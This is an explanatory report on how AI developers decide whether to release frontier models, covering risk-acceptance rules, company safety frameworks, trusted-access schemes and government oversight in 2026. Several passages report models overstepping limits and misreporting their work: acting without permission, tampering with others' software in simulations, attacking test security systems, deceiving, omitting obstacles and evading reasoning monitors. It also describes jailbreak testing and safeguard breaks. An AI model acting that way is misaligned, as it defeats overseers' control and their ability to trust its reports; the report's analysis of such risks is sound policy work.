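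For example, two advisers who both call a risk low might not realise that they disagree unless they give numbers. Suppose one expects 20 attempts a year and an uplift of 5 percentage points, while the other expects 2,000 attempts and an uplift of 0.05 points. If they agree on the other two numbers in the first example, both will arrive at $200 million a year. But a trial that ruled out any uplift above 1 point should cut the first adviser's estimate by at least 80% and leave the second's unchanged.

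Murray and colleagues point out that the nuclear and aviation industries also took decades to develop their methods of estimating risk. The comparison is only partly encouraging. Engineers can test a valve thousands of times and count how often it fails, but attackers change their methods when an AI system's safeguards improve, so past failure rates are a weaker guide to future ones.

Comparisons between safeguards are more reliable than estimates of total harm. If a new classifier halves the share of attackers who get through and changes nothing else, it halves the expected harm, whatever the other three numbers are. An estimate of total harm is most useful when a developer states it as a range. If the range runs from $20 million to $2 billion and the most harm anyone would accept is $5 billion, the estimate is good enough to act on. If the limit is $300 million, the developer needs better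 evidence, and quoting only the central figure of $200 million would hide the possibility that the harm exceeds the limit.

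## How much remaining risk is acceptable?

To decide whether to release a model that is estimated to cause between $20 million and $2 billion of harm a year, somebody has to judge how much harm is too much, and more testing can't settle that. Engineers, regulators and AI companies have used five main rules to make this judgment: set a fixed limit on the probability of harm, reduce risk as far as is practicable, weigh benefits against harms, compare the model with what is already available, or require a minimum set of safeguards. These rules can lead to opposite decisions about the same weakness.

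### A fixed limit on the probability of harm

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses the numerical risk limits in aviation and nuclear power as models for AI. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from flying on and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. If a fleet flew 50 million hours a year, a failure at that limit would happen about once in 20 years. In the UK nuclear industry, a plant is unacceptable if it has more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of killing a member of the public. A risk below one in a million per year is "broadly acceptable".

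For AI, the limit might be how much a model may raise the yearly chance of a cyberattack of a given size. A company that writes this limit down in advance can't wait for its test results and then call whatever risk they show tolerable. It can still choose the cheapest safeguards that keep it under the limit.

Nobody can measure the risk well enough to compare it with the limit. Koessler and colleagues add that a strict limit gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. They therefore recommend using the limit indirectly. A developer would start from the risk it is willing to accept, work out which model capabilities would push the risk above that level and which safeguards would bring it back down, and then base its daily decisions on capability tests. The developer would still have to guess, but it would do so once, in writing, where experts can criticise it, instead of under pressure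 before each launch.

Copying the nuclear figures for AI would be a mistake, because they limit the risk to each individual. A nuclear plant mostly endangers people who live nearby, whereas an AI-assisted attack could hit anyone. In a country of 60 million, a one-in-a-million yearly risk of death for each person means an average of 60 deaths a year. A limit for AI would have to apply to the total risk across the country, or to the chance of an event of a certain size.

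### As low as reasonably practicable

A fixed limit gives developers no reason to reduce risk further once they are below it. British safety regulators therefore combine limits with a duty to keep risk "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, sorts risks into three bands. For members of the public, the two nuclear figures are the boundaries between these bands. Above the upper boundary, an operator normally has to stop or change the activity. Below the lower boundary, the regulator expects little more. In between, the operator must keep adding safeguards until the cost of the next one would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

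If a model is expected to add $200 million of harm a year, a classifier that costs $10 million a year and halves that harm is clearly required. A second safeguard that costs $30 million and prevents another $20 million of harm is probably required too, because it costs only 1.5 times the harm it prevents. A third that costs $50 million and prevents $1 million of harm isn't required. The developer may then release the model with $80 million of expected harm remaining, provided that the risk is below the upper limit for acceptable risk.

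This approach suits AI in one respect, because it depends mostly on how much each safeguard reduces the risk, which developers can estimate better than the total risk. They have to weigh that reduction against the harmless requests the safeguard blocks, as well as the computing power it uses. The overhead varies a good deal. Anthropic's latest classifiers add about 1% to computing costs, while Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%.

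Critics can object that ALARP seems to let a developer release a model, however dangerous, if every remaining safeguard is too expensive. Open-weight models are the worst case, since few safeguards survive once other people can alter the model, and their developers could truthfully say that they had added all the practicable ones. But no expense excuses a risk above the upper limit of what is tolerable, and keeping the weights private is itself a practicable step. Somebody still has to put a number on that limit, so the difficulty of measuring total risk comes back for the most dangerous models.

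### Benefits against harms

A fixed limit on risk is the same for a model that helps prevent thousands of cyberattacks as for one that writes advertising copy. Counting the good a model does seems more sensible. If defenders use a model to prevent $500 million of losses a year and attackers use it to cause an extra $200 million, withholding it leaves society $300 million a year worse off.

That total doesn't show who gains and who loses. The prevented losses might be at banks with large security teams, and the added ones at small hospitals that have nobody to install patches. The hospitals would then bear losses for the banks' protection without having been asked. Koessler and colleagues note that people sometimes treat the consent of those affected as a condition for accepting a risk. As an example of a partial remedy, they cite the stricter limits that US oil and gas facilities face on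 the risk to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A developer could similarly give extra weight to harm to people who can't protect themselves, or cap the risk to any one group before adding up the benefits.

Benefits are about as hard to measure as harms, and the company that sells the model usually estimates both. Even when average benefits exceed average harms, a steady gain may not make up for a small chance of a pandemic. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) concludes that developers can explain their own thresholds, but deciding which trade-offs are acceptable requires public discussion.

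### Marginal risk and the ratchet

A developer can also ask how much risk its release adds beyond that of the models and tools people already have. Anthropic's main defence of Fable 5 in June 2026 was that weaker public models could find the same software flaws. This reasoning is often right. If an attacker can already get the same help from another model, withholding the new one protects nobody and deprives the developer's customers of its use.

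The objection is that every developer can claim to add little risk beyond what earlier releases already pose, and each release then becomes part of the baseline for the next. The Frontier Model Forum calls the result "risk creep". Suppose each new model raises the expected harm from AI misuse by 10%, and every company considers that negligible. After ten releases the expected harm is 2.6 times its original level, and after twenty it is 6.7 times, although every company has followed the rule. The least careful company can also raise the baseline for everyone by releasing a dangerous model.

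The reply that withholding protects nobody still holds for any single release, but only if the same help is available elsewhere. A rival's hosted model may not meet that condition, because it may have the same ability behind much better safeguards, and the rival may repair a known jailbreak next week or close the attacker's account. Even two equally well-protected models give an attacker more chances than one, because their weaknesses may differ. Timm and colleagues warn that an attacker who fails with one model can look for another. The reply is strongest when the alternative is an open-weight model, which nobody can recall.

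Developers can expose the ratchet by measuring from a fixed date. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) tests whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons by comparing it with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly suggests measuring help with new kinds of weapon against a world with only the best AI models of 2023. In the example, measuring from a fixed date would show a total increase of 160% by the tenth release, rather than just the latest 10%.

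A fixed baseline also has drawbacks. The Frontier Model Forum points out that it could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. A fixed baseline is better for measuring how dangerous the whole situation has become, and a moving one is better for judging whether a single company would help by withdrawing. If the danger is high and no company can reduce it alone, the right conclusion is that companies need to act together or a government needs to make them, not that the danger is acceptable.

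### A minimum set of safeguards

All four of these approaches need some estimate of harm. FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, version 1.0, does not, because it requires only that a developer do what competent developers already do. Timm and colleagues say that working out how secure a model needs to be takes deep risk modelling, but that setting a minimum is much more straightforward.

The standard covers mass-casualty weapons and cyberattacks. Developers should use "reasonable, state-of-the-art safeguards" so that no known or easily found version of the jailbreak techniques FAR.AI used in its tests, alone or combined, can reliably get operational help. They can meet the standard with publicly described defences that several companies already use, such as separate filters on requests and answers and monitoring of the model's reasoning.

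Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short in those tests. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, or of their predecessors, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The older models' results are evidence that the standard isn't too demanding, since two companies had apparently met it a generation earlier.

Passing is a poor measure of risk because the standard is the same for a model that barely helps attackers as for one at OpenAI's Critical level, although a jailbreak of the second could do far more damage. Like the tests, version 1.0 leaves out attacks that adapt to the model's answers. Timm and colleagues accept that meeting the standard doesn't guarantee a secure model, but they say people can readily jailbreak a model that fails it, in ways better engineering would have prevented.

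The standard can therefore justify rejecting a release, but not approving one. Outsiders can check it without the company's help or an estimate of the number of terrorists. It can also become stricter over time, because FAR.AI plans to revise it as defences improve. Comparisons with other models tend to become more lenient, because each risky release makes the next one easier to justify.

### One vulnerability, five verdicts

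In a hypothetical case, a company is about to release a model that helps software suppliers secure hospital record systems. Its testers find a jailbreak that gets the model to exploit unknown flaws in those systems.

- The chance that someone uses the jailbreak for a $4 billion attack within a year is 1 in 2,000, so the expected harm is $2 million a year.
- Legitimate users would prevent $50 million of damage a year.
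- A fix would remove 90% of the risk, or $1.8 million of expected harm a year. It would cost $5 million a year, mainly because of harmless requests that it would block.
- No other public model can find these flaws.
- A specialist needed three weeks to develop the jailbreak by adapting it to the model's answers, and nobody has published it.

Suppose also that a regulator treats a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 as unacceptable for an attack of this size, and a chance below 1 in 100,000 as broadly acceptable.

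| Rule | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit | Release | 1 in 2,000 is below the limit of 1 in 1,000 |
| As low as reasonably practicable | Fix first | The risk is in the middle band, and the fix costs less than three times what it saves |
| Benefits against harms | Release | $50 million outweighs $2 million, and the fix costs more than it saves |
| Marginal risk | Fix first | Attackers can't get this help from any other model |
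| Minimum safeguards | Release | The jailbreak isn't a known or easily found one |

Small changes reverse some of these conclusions. If the company counts harm to hospitals three times as heavily as the cost to its customers, the fix saves the equivalent of $5.4 million and becomes worth its cost. If a rival releases an open-weight model that can find the same flaws, the company can cite that model as a reason to skip the fix, even though hospitals are now in more danger.

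If someone publishes the jailbreak, the five rules no longer disagree, and the company has to act under all of them. Suppose the chance of an attack rises to 1 in 50. That is 20 times the regulator's limit, and the expected harm of $80 million is more than the model's benefits. The $5 million fix would now save $72 million a year. The ability is still unavailable elsewhere, and anybody can now copy the jailbreak. The choice of rule therefore matters most when few people know about a weakness, as is usually the case just before a launch.

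### What the companies have written down

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable". Koessler and colleagues note that the companies could define these thresholds by what a model can do, without estimating risk, and most have done so. None of the main texts now in use sets a maximum probability of harm.

| Text | Main rule | Numbers |
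|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Benefits against harms, sometimes with marginal risk, plus minimum safeguards for chemical and biological weapons | No acceptable probability |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 (April 2025) | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm, with an exception based on marginal risk | A size for severe harm, but no acceptable probability |
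| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 (April 2026) | Capability levels, followed by a judgement about acceptability | None announced |
| EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI | Each developer sets and justifies its own criteria | No common limit on probability |

Anthropic has changed its rule the most. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) described itself as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that would "keep risks below acceptable levels", which implied that the company would pause if it couldn't build those safeguards. Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped that language. Anthropic argues that the danger depends on what every developer does, so if it stopped alone, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace.

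Under the current version, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months and explains whether, and why, it thinks the benefits of its models justify the risks. The chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy normally approve the report. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it. Anthropic has also promised to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models. That addresses part of the ratchet problem, because readers could see the total risk growing, but it doesn't stop the growth.

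Anthropic still commits to delay in a few situations. The main one is when it has, or will soon have, a model able to automate or dramatically speed up AI research and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close. As long as it believed it had a significant lead, it would then require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic (2026) also says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, which is a much weaker assurance than a commitment to pause.

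Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning that might have prompted governments to act, and a report that describes the risk as too high but justifies the release won't have the same effect. But they came to see the new version more favourably. The old pledge let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. It also discouraged the company from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger a pause. They conclude that honesty about constraints is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep.

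How much was lost depends on how firm the pledge was. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal defence of the rewrite, says Anthropic could always revise its commitments and had said so. A commenter on the forum LessWrong replied that the old text clearly read as unconditional and that making it conditional was a massive change. Both seem right, since the escape clause existed but was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund say Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

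OpenAI's framework reads more like a fixed limit, which is that safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" severe harm. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. But the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". Koessler and colleagues say that regulators in other industries very rarely use purely verbal limits like this one.

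A limit stated in words can still lead a company to withhold a model. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it had withheld GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. But outsiders can't tell how close the model came to meeting them, or whether different executives would have made the same decision. The rule for Critical models was stricter on paper, requiring OpenAI to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. When OpenAI gave Astra that rating in September, it required stronger safeguards, decided for itself what they had to be and whether they were enough, and went ahead with the release.

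OpenAI also lets itself appeal to marginal risk in limited cases. According to the Frontier Model Forum, it may relax its requirements if another company has released a similarly capable system without comparable protections. It must first confirm that this wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, then announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Companies could still weaken their safeguards in response to one another. These conditions would slow that process, because each company would have to stay a little more careful than the one it cited, but they wouldn't stop it, since a company can be more careful than a reckless competitor and still add to the danger.

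Google DeepMind (2025) says its risk assessments include "explicit determinations of risk acceptability", but its announcements don't specify how much risk would be acceptable. According to the Frontier Model Forum's description of an earlier version of Google's framework, Google's adoption of its own protocols could depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. Google argued that some safeguards have much less social value if only one company uses them, and Anthropic later gave the same reason for dropping its pledge.

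The EU leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable, but its Code of Practice makes that decision a formal step. Companies that sign the Code define tiers of risk, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and justify their decision. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May (OpenAI, 2026), shows how OpenAI applies this. It sorts models into tiers by capability, adds a safety margin, and treats a model as having crossed a threshold unless OpenAI can rule that out. It also records when its justification could stop holding, which is useful because a single published jailbreak can change the risk estimate.

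Defining risk tiers in advance is closer to ordinary risk management than a general promise to be careful is. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) describes the standard process, in which an organisation sets its criteria for acceptable risk before it analyses the risks, so that the results can't influence the criteria. A company that defines its tiers in advance has done part of this, but if it leaves the acceptable probability open until the end, it can still choose one that lets it release the model it wants to release.

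The texts also differ on which harms they cover. OpenAI's governance framework, which it wrote to comply with California law, covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of losses in one incident. The hypothetical $4 billion attack on hospitals would count, but it would fall far short of the hundreds of billions of dollars in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Anthropic's policy reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms such as existential threats and the destabilisation of global systems, and has no capability threshold for cyberattacks. A jailbreak that led to the hospital attack could therefore be compatible with both companies' main safety policies, however likely the attack was.

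## What can a developer do other than release or withhold a model?

The company with the hospital jailbreak also had options other than releasing its model immediately or withholding it until the jailbreak was fixed. It could sell the model but block it from writing exploits, give that ability only to firms that maintain hospital software, or give those firms the full model months before anyone else. Anthropic and OpenAI took measures of all three kinds in 2026.

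### Options between full release and none

| Option | What it reduces | Main cost | Can the developer reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block one capability | The help attackers get in that field | Defenders lose the same help | Yes, by changing the filters |
| Vet users | The number of attackers with access | Honest users who fail the checks or never apply are left out | Yes, by opening or closing accounts |
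| Release in stages | The number of people exposed to faults nobody has found yet | Later customers wait | Yes, by stopping at any stage |
| Keep the model internal | Misuse by outsiders | Nobody outside the company can use it | Yes, by releasing it later |
| Delay | All misuse until release, and afterwards whatever the extra work prevents | Lost sales and benefits, and ground lost to rivals | It can end the delay but can't recover the time |
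| Withdraw | Further misuse | Customers lose a tool they rely on | Yes, by restoring it |

It is safer for a developer to restrict a model at first and loosen the restrictions later. If the restrictions prove unnecessary, honest users lose some weeks of work. If the developer instead releases the model freely and then finds a serious fault, it can stop further answers, as Anthropic did within five hours of the government's letter about Fable 5, but attackers keep any exploits they already have.

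Combining these measures can also multiply their effects. In the earlier invented example, a model added $200 million of expected harm a year. Vetting that turned away 90% of attackers would cut this to $20 million. If early access also let defenders halve the damage from each successful attack, the figure would fall to $10 million. The real reduction would probably be smaller, because attackers who can fool an identity check are likely to be more capable than average.

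### Mythos Preview and the chosen defenders

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April and said it would not release the model publicly. In weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws, including critical ones in every major operating system and web browser, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI constraints must come before deployment, not after* (2026), an opinion piece by John Waller of the security firm UltraViolet Cyber. Anthropic said it first needed better safeguards to detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Meanwhile, it set up Project Glasswing, a $100 million scheme in which 50 technology and infrastructure organisations would find and repair flaws before attackers had a comparable model.

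This is an example of trusted access, which gives vetted users capabilities that a developer blocks for the public. It keeps most attackers away from the model and reduces the harm they can do later. If a browser maker uses Mythos to find and fix a flaw, everyone who installs the update is safer. But a hospital gains nothing if none of the partners checks the software it uses, or if it installs updates a year late.

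Waller calls the decision a pause, but it was closer to a very small release. Only nine weeks later, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers and kept the less restricted Mythos 5 for selected partners. For most customers, the company had moved from vetting users to blocking particular capabilities.

### GPT-6 Astra and its tiers of access

OpenAI delayed parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release for several weeks while it strengthened safeguards. It then began a staged release on 3 September, two days after rating the model Critical in cyber. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that organisations in OpenAI's trusted-access programme, Daybreak, got access first, and that paying ChatGPT users and developers were to follow within days. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) says the early access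 was meant to let businesses address vulnerabilities. Few businesses can fix much in a few days, so most of the protection had to come from the public version's refusals.

According to an OpenAI statement in Thurrott's *OpenAI Releases New GPT-6 Astra Frontier Model*, the released model reviews code for security flaws and repairs them, but won't write exploits that prove a flaw is real. A defender can therefore use Astra to fix a suspected flaw, but needs another tool to confirm that an attacker could have exploited the flaw.

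OpenAI's Daybreak cybersecurity programme has two tiers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Expands Daybreak Cybersecurity Programme, Launches More Permissive GPT-5.6-Cyber Model* (2026). Blue supports defensive work such as code review and malware analysis. Red gives access to specialised models for authorised security testing, including work on exploits. Applicants to either tier must prove their identity and make legal declarations about their work. OpenAI said it would also require hardware security keys for individual accounts from September.

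In August, OpenAI published figures for the previous generation of models. The public GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% of advanced requests, such as combining several exploits into one attack. The same model completed 2% under Blue, and the Red model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, completed 95%. TechRadar said in *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* that it couldn't verify these results. If they are right, approval for Blue made almost no difference to how many advanced requests the model completed, although Blue may still have helped with the defensive tasks it was designed for. OpenAI planned to open Astra's advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through Blue.

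OpenAI also has Astra refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts the company considers higher risk. This way, most customers don't have to submit any paperwork, but OpenAI has little evidence for judging the risk of a newly opened account.

The safeguards also affect people who don't work in security. OpenAI warned that its monitoring might slow or stop legitimate work, including long agent tasks with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. A ChatGPT user can review a paused action and continue, but when a business runs Astra through its own software, the task stops.

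### GPT-6.1 Astra, a fault in the model itself

Vetting users does little when the model misbehaves for honest users. OpenAI had planned to put GPT-6.1 Astra into ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in October, but confirmed on 28 September that it would not (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model sometimes went ahead with tasks without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. It was also more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done.

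A classifier for harmful requests would miss these faults, because the request itself may be harmless, such as tidying a folder. Strict limits on the model's tools would help but would also make it somewhat less appealing. Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted* reports that GPT-6.1 handled complex jobs on its own better than GPT-6 Astra and was less "lazy". Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between respecting boundaries and persisting when a task gets hard.

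Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had already released, also tampered with other people's software without permission in AISI simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed such an attack in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. In some runs, Astra continued after testers had told it that anything not listed was out of bounds.

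OpenAI's own test ranked the two models in the opposite order. OpenAI gave them very hard hacking tasks and checked whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. Sol tried to in 56% of tests and Astra in none. Neither OpenAI nor AISI used the normal production safeguards, and AISI said that Astra's behaviour may have changed if it realised it was in a simulation. The conflicting results suggest that a model can learn to avoid one kind of misbehaviour but still engage in another. They also make it hard for outsiders to tell how much worse GPT-6.1 was than the model OpenAI had released.

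OpenAI launched a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, seven weeks after shelving GPT-6.1. According to its system card, quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. Inaccurate reporting was one of the reasons for shelving GPT-6.1, so that problem had not gone away completely. The quoted comparisons with GPT-6 Astra don't show how much OpenAI had improved on the shelved model.

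Mowshowitz argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because tests become more misleading as models improve. The system card partly supports him, since GPT-6.2 showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested and was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning in some tests. OpenAI also found that the model had become less resistant to jailbreaks, and made it refuse more high-risk requests before release. The model kept the Critical cyber rating and was the first OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up AI research.

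### Internal use and the cost of delay

Withholding a model keeps it away from customers, but its developer may still train and use similar models. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July were running in an internal test. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* explains that employees who use a model before release may give it access to the internet and to the company's messages and code. Keeping a model internal therefore protects the public from malicious customers better than from the model's own mistakes.

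After a model in training reached the internet in September, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days. It has since built a control that can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of a stop command. That is fast enough to limit many accidents if someone notices the problem and gives the command.

A company that pauses also loses time to its rivals. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI said its pause had hurt it competitively, and that it had paused without knowing whether other laboratories followed comparable standards. Anthropic delayed the initial training of new models by six weeks and said the decision was unrelated to any safety incident. Neither company has published how much it lost by delaying.

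### The case against restricted access

Restrictions leave out many people who need protection. OpenAI says "thousands" of security professionals take part in Daybreak, but far more people look after computer systems. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026) reports complaints from some security researchers that the limits on Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. Like Cisco Talos's complaint about refusals, theirs holds only where the open-weight models can do the same work.

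A developer can find flaws itself and share the repairs, which helps outsiders without giving them access to the model. OpenAI says its specialised model GPT-6 Cyber, which it offered to some Red customers in November, found at least 81 new vulnerabilities in Firefox, all since patched. OpenAI also spent $1.2 million on a search of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and prepared patches for 948 potential issues. At about $1,270 each, that is cheap if most of the issues are real. This approach works well for public code, but OpenAI can't use it to fix a hospital's badly configured network that it has never seen.

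The company also chooses whom to protect, and it has commercial reasons to favour large customers and well-known partners. A bank with a security department can apply more easily than a small clinic. Even selecting fairly by technical skill would favour organisations that are already well defended.

Attackers can also steal or misuse approved accounts. If each account had a 0.1% chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others, a programme with 50 accounts would have about a 5% chance of at least one breach. With 5,000 accounts, the chance would be over 99%. Letting in more defenders therefore makes a breach more likely, and a stolen Red account is especially useful to an attacker because the Red models refuse so little. Hardware keys make accounts harder to take over, because a stolen password isn't enough to log in, but they don't stop an approved user from working for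 someone else. US officials had a similar concern about Mythos when they suspected that one organisation with access had ties to China.

These objections are good reasons to widen access gradually, monitor approved accounts and share fixes with outsiders. They don't show that Anthropic should have released Mythos Preview to everyone in April, when it had no adequate safeguards for the model.

### Why nobody can recall published weights

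Every measure in the table works only if the developer controls the computers that run the model. The developer of an open-weight model can delete it from its own website, but downloaded copies keep working, and users don't have to install a safer version. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave this lack of control as the reason for postponing an open-weight model in July 2025 to do more safety checks, according to Rambler's *OpenAI снова отложила выпуск своей открытой модели ИИ*.

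The difference between hosting a model and publishing its weights matters most when a developer discovers a danger after release. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a fault that would cause $1 billion of harm a year. If the developer hosts the model and withdraws it after a month, the expected harm is about $8 million. If the developer has published the weights and the harm continues for three years, the expected harm is $300 million.

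This is an argument for waiting to publish, not for never publishing. Open-weight models have benefits, as Hugging Face found when its usual hosted model refused to help investigate the July attack. Once other open-weight models have the same dangerous abilities, publishing another adds much less risk. A developer can still publish later if it waits, but it can't undo publishing too early. Theft of the weights would be just as permanent, so a company that keeps a model private also has to protect the files. OpenAI says it encrypts saved copies of Astra-class models partly for this reason.

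### How much time a restriction buys

A restriction protects people until attackers can get equally good help another way. They might use a rival's hosted model, an open-weight model, or stolen access.

Rivals can catch up quickly. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was available within ten weeks of the Mythos Preview announcement, and The Decoder reported that it matched Mythos in cyberattack tests. AISI broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours, so a skilled attacker may have had help comparable to Mythos by mid-June. Less skilled attackers would probably have had to wait for an open-weight model or a published jailbreak.

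Testers can measure how far open-weight models lag by counting the months between a closed model reaching a score and an open-weight model matching it. The test should involve finding and exploiting flaws, because a model can catch up on general exams while still being well behind at hacking. If the lag were between three months and a year, a restriction that began with Mythos Preview in April 2026 would delay public access to that level of hacking ability until sometime between July 2026 and April 2027.

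How much defenders gain from that time depends on how fast they install patches. In the example below, software makers take one month to write a patch, and the number of unpatched systems then halves every two months.

| Assumed lag of open-weight models | Systems still unrepaired when they catch up |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% |
| 6 months | 18% |
| 12 months | 2% |

Here, extending the restriction from three months to six protects about a third of all systems, and extending it to a year protects another 16%. Installing repairs faster would help as much as a longer restriction, and developers and governments can fund that without waiting to see how quickly rivals improve. But each published repair shows attackers where the flaw was, so unrepaired systems may be in danger before any open-weight model catches up.

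The measured lag would also help a developer decide when to loosen a restriction, since blocking exploits that an open-weight model can write does little good. By then the developer will probably have a stronger model to restrict, so defenders without early access may get each generation's abilities at about the same time as attackers do.

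## Who should decide whether a model is released?

Anthropic chose to restrict Mythos Preview, and OpenAI chose to stage the release of Astra and shelve GPT-6.1. The US government overruled a developer only in the case of Fable 5, using a power that Congress had created for other purposes. As of early December 2026, no US law required developers to get anyone's approval before releasing a frontier model, though several proposals in Congress would change that.

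### Inside the companies

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group recommends whether to accept the remaining risk, but it can't stop a release. The company's Preparedness Framework gives the final decision to the chief executive or someone he designates.

A committee of directors has more power. When OpenAI made its Safety and Security Committee an independent body in 2024, The Decoder reported that it could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. OpenAI's *Update on safety and security practices* says the committee reviewed the safety assessment of the 2024 model o1 and would receive regular reports on later models. The committee, chaired by Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter, now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls the company.

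It isn't clear how often these bodies examine a release. In its November account of the process, OpenAI wrote that its decisions "may be reviewed" with the advisory group and overseen by the committee. This wording doesn't commit OpenAI to having either body examine a given model.

The members of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can appoint some of its directors. Anthropic needs the trust's approval for a Risk Report only when the case for going ahead relies heavily on marginal risk. Otherwise, management approves the report. In April, Anthropic also let the trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the choice of reviewers. The trust can therefore get evidence that doesn't come from management, but in most cases it can't refuse a release.

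Eleven other companies have adopted safety frameworks like Anthropic's, according to Williams and Freund, but each company writes its own rules and can change them. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that developers told British MPs they would not release unsafe models. The MPs also heard that companies set different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether they have met them.

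### Outside the companies

President Trump's executive order of 2 June asks developers to cooperate but does not require it. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners. The order explicitly rules out mandatory licences or permits. Axios' *Scoop* reports that White House adviser David Sacks secured that limit because he thought the biggest laboratories would capture a licensing system.

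Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on two Anthropic models, with financial and civil penalties for violations. Export controls can therefore block a release in practice. But they are meant to keep technology from foreign adversaries, so they include no test of whether a model's safeguards are good enough.

The European Commission has broader standing powers over AI models than any US agency. Since 2 August 2026, it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a developer, evaluate the model, and require the developer to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But developers don't need the Commission's approval before release, so it might not act until a dangerous model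 is on sale.

Illinois and California have passed laws on AI audits. An audit can provide evidence about a model without determining whether its developer may release it. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes two California laws signed in September. One sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and the other creates a register of auditors with standards for their independence. In November, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that would make independent testing compulsory and let the state order an emergency shutdown. The legislature would have to approve both measures.

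The White House accord that six technology executives signed in September is voluntary. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that it relies largely on measures such as internal and external safety audits, and that Trump has encouraged "self-policing". Seven companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made similar promises in a text announced in Paris on 9 November. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) notes that the announcement specified no timetable or sanctions.

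| Body or arrangement | Power to block a release | Power to demand evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | None, it makes recommendations | Reviews OpenAI's own evidence |
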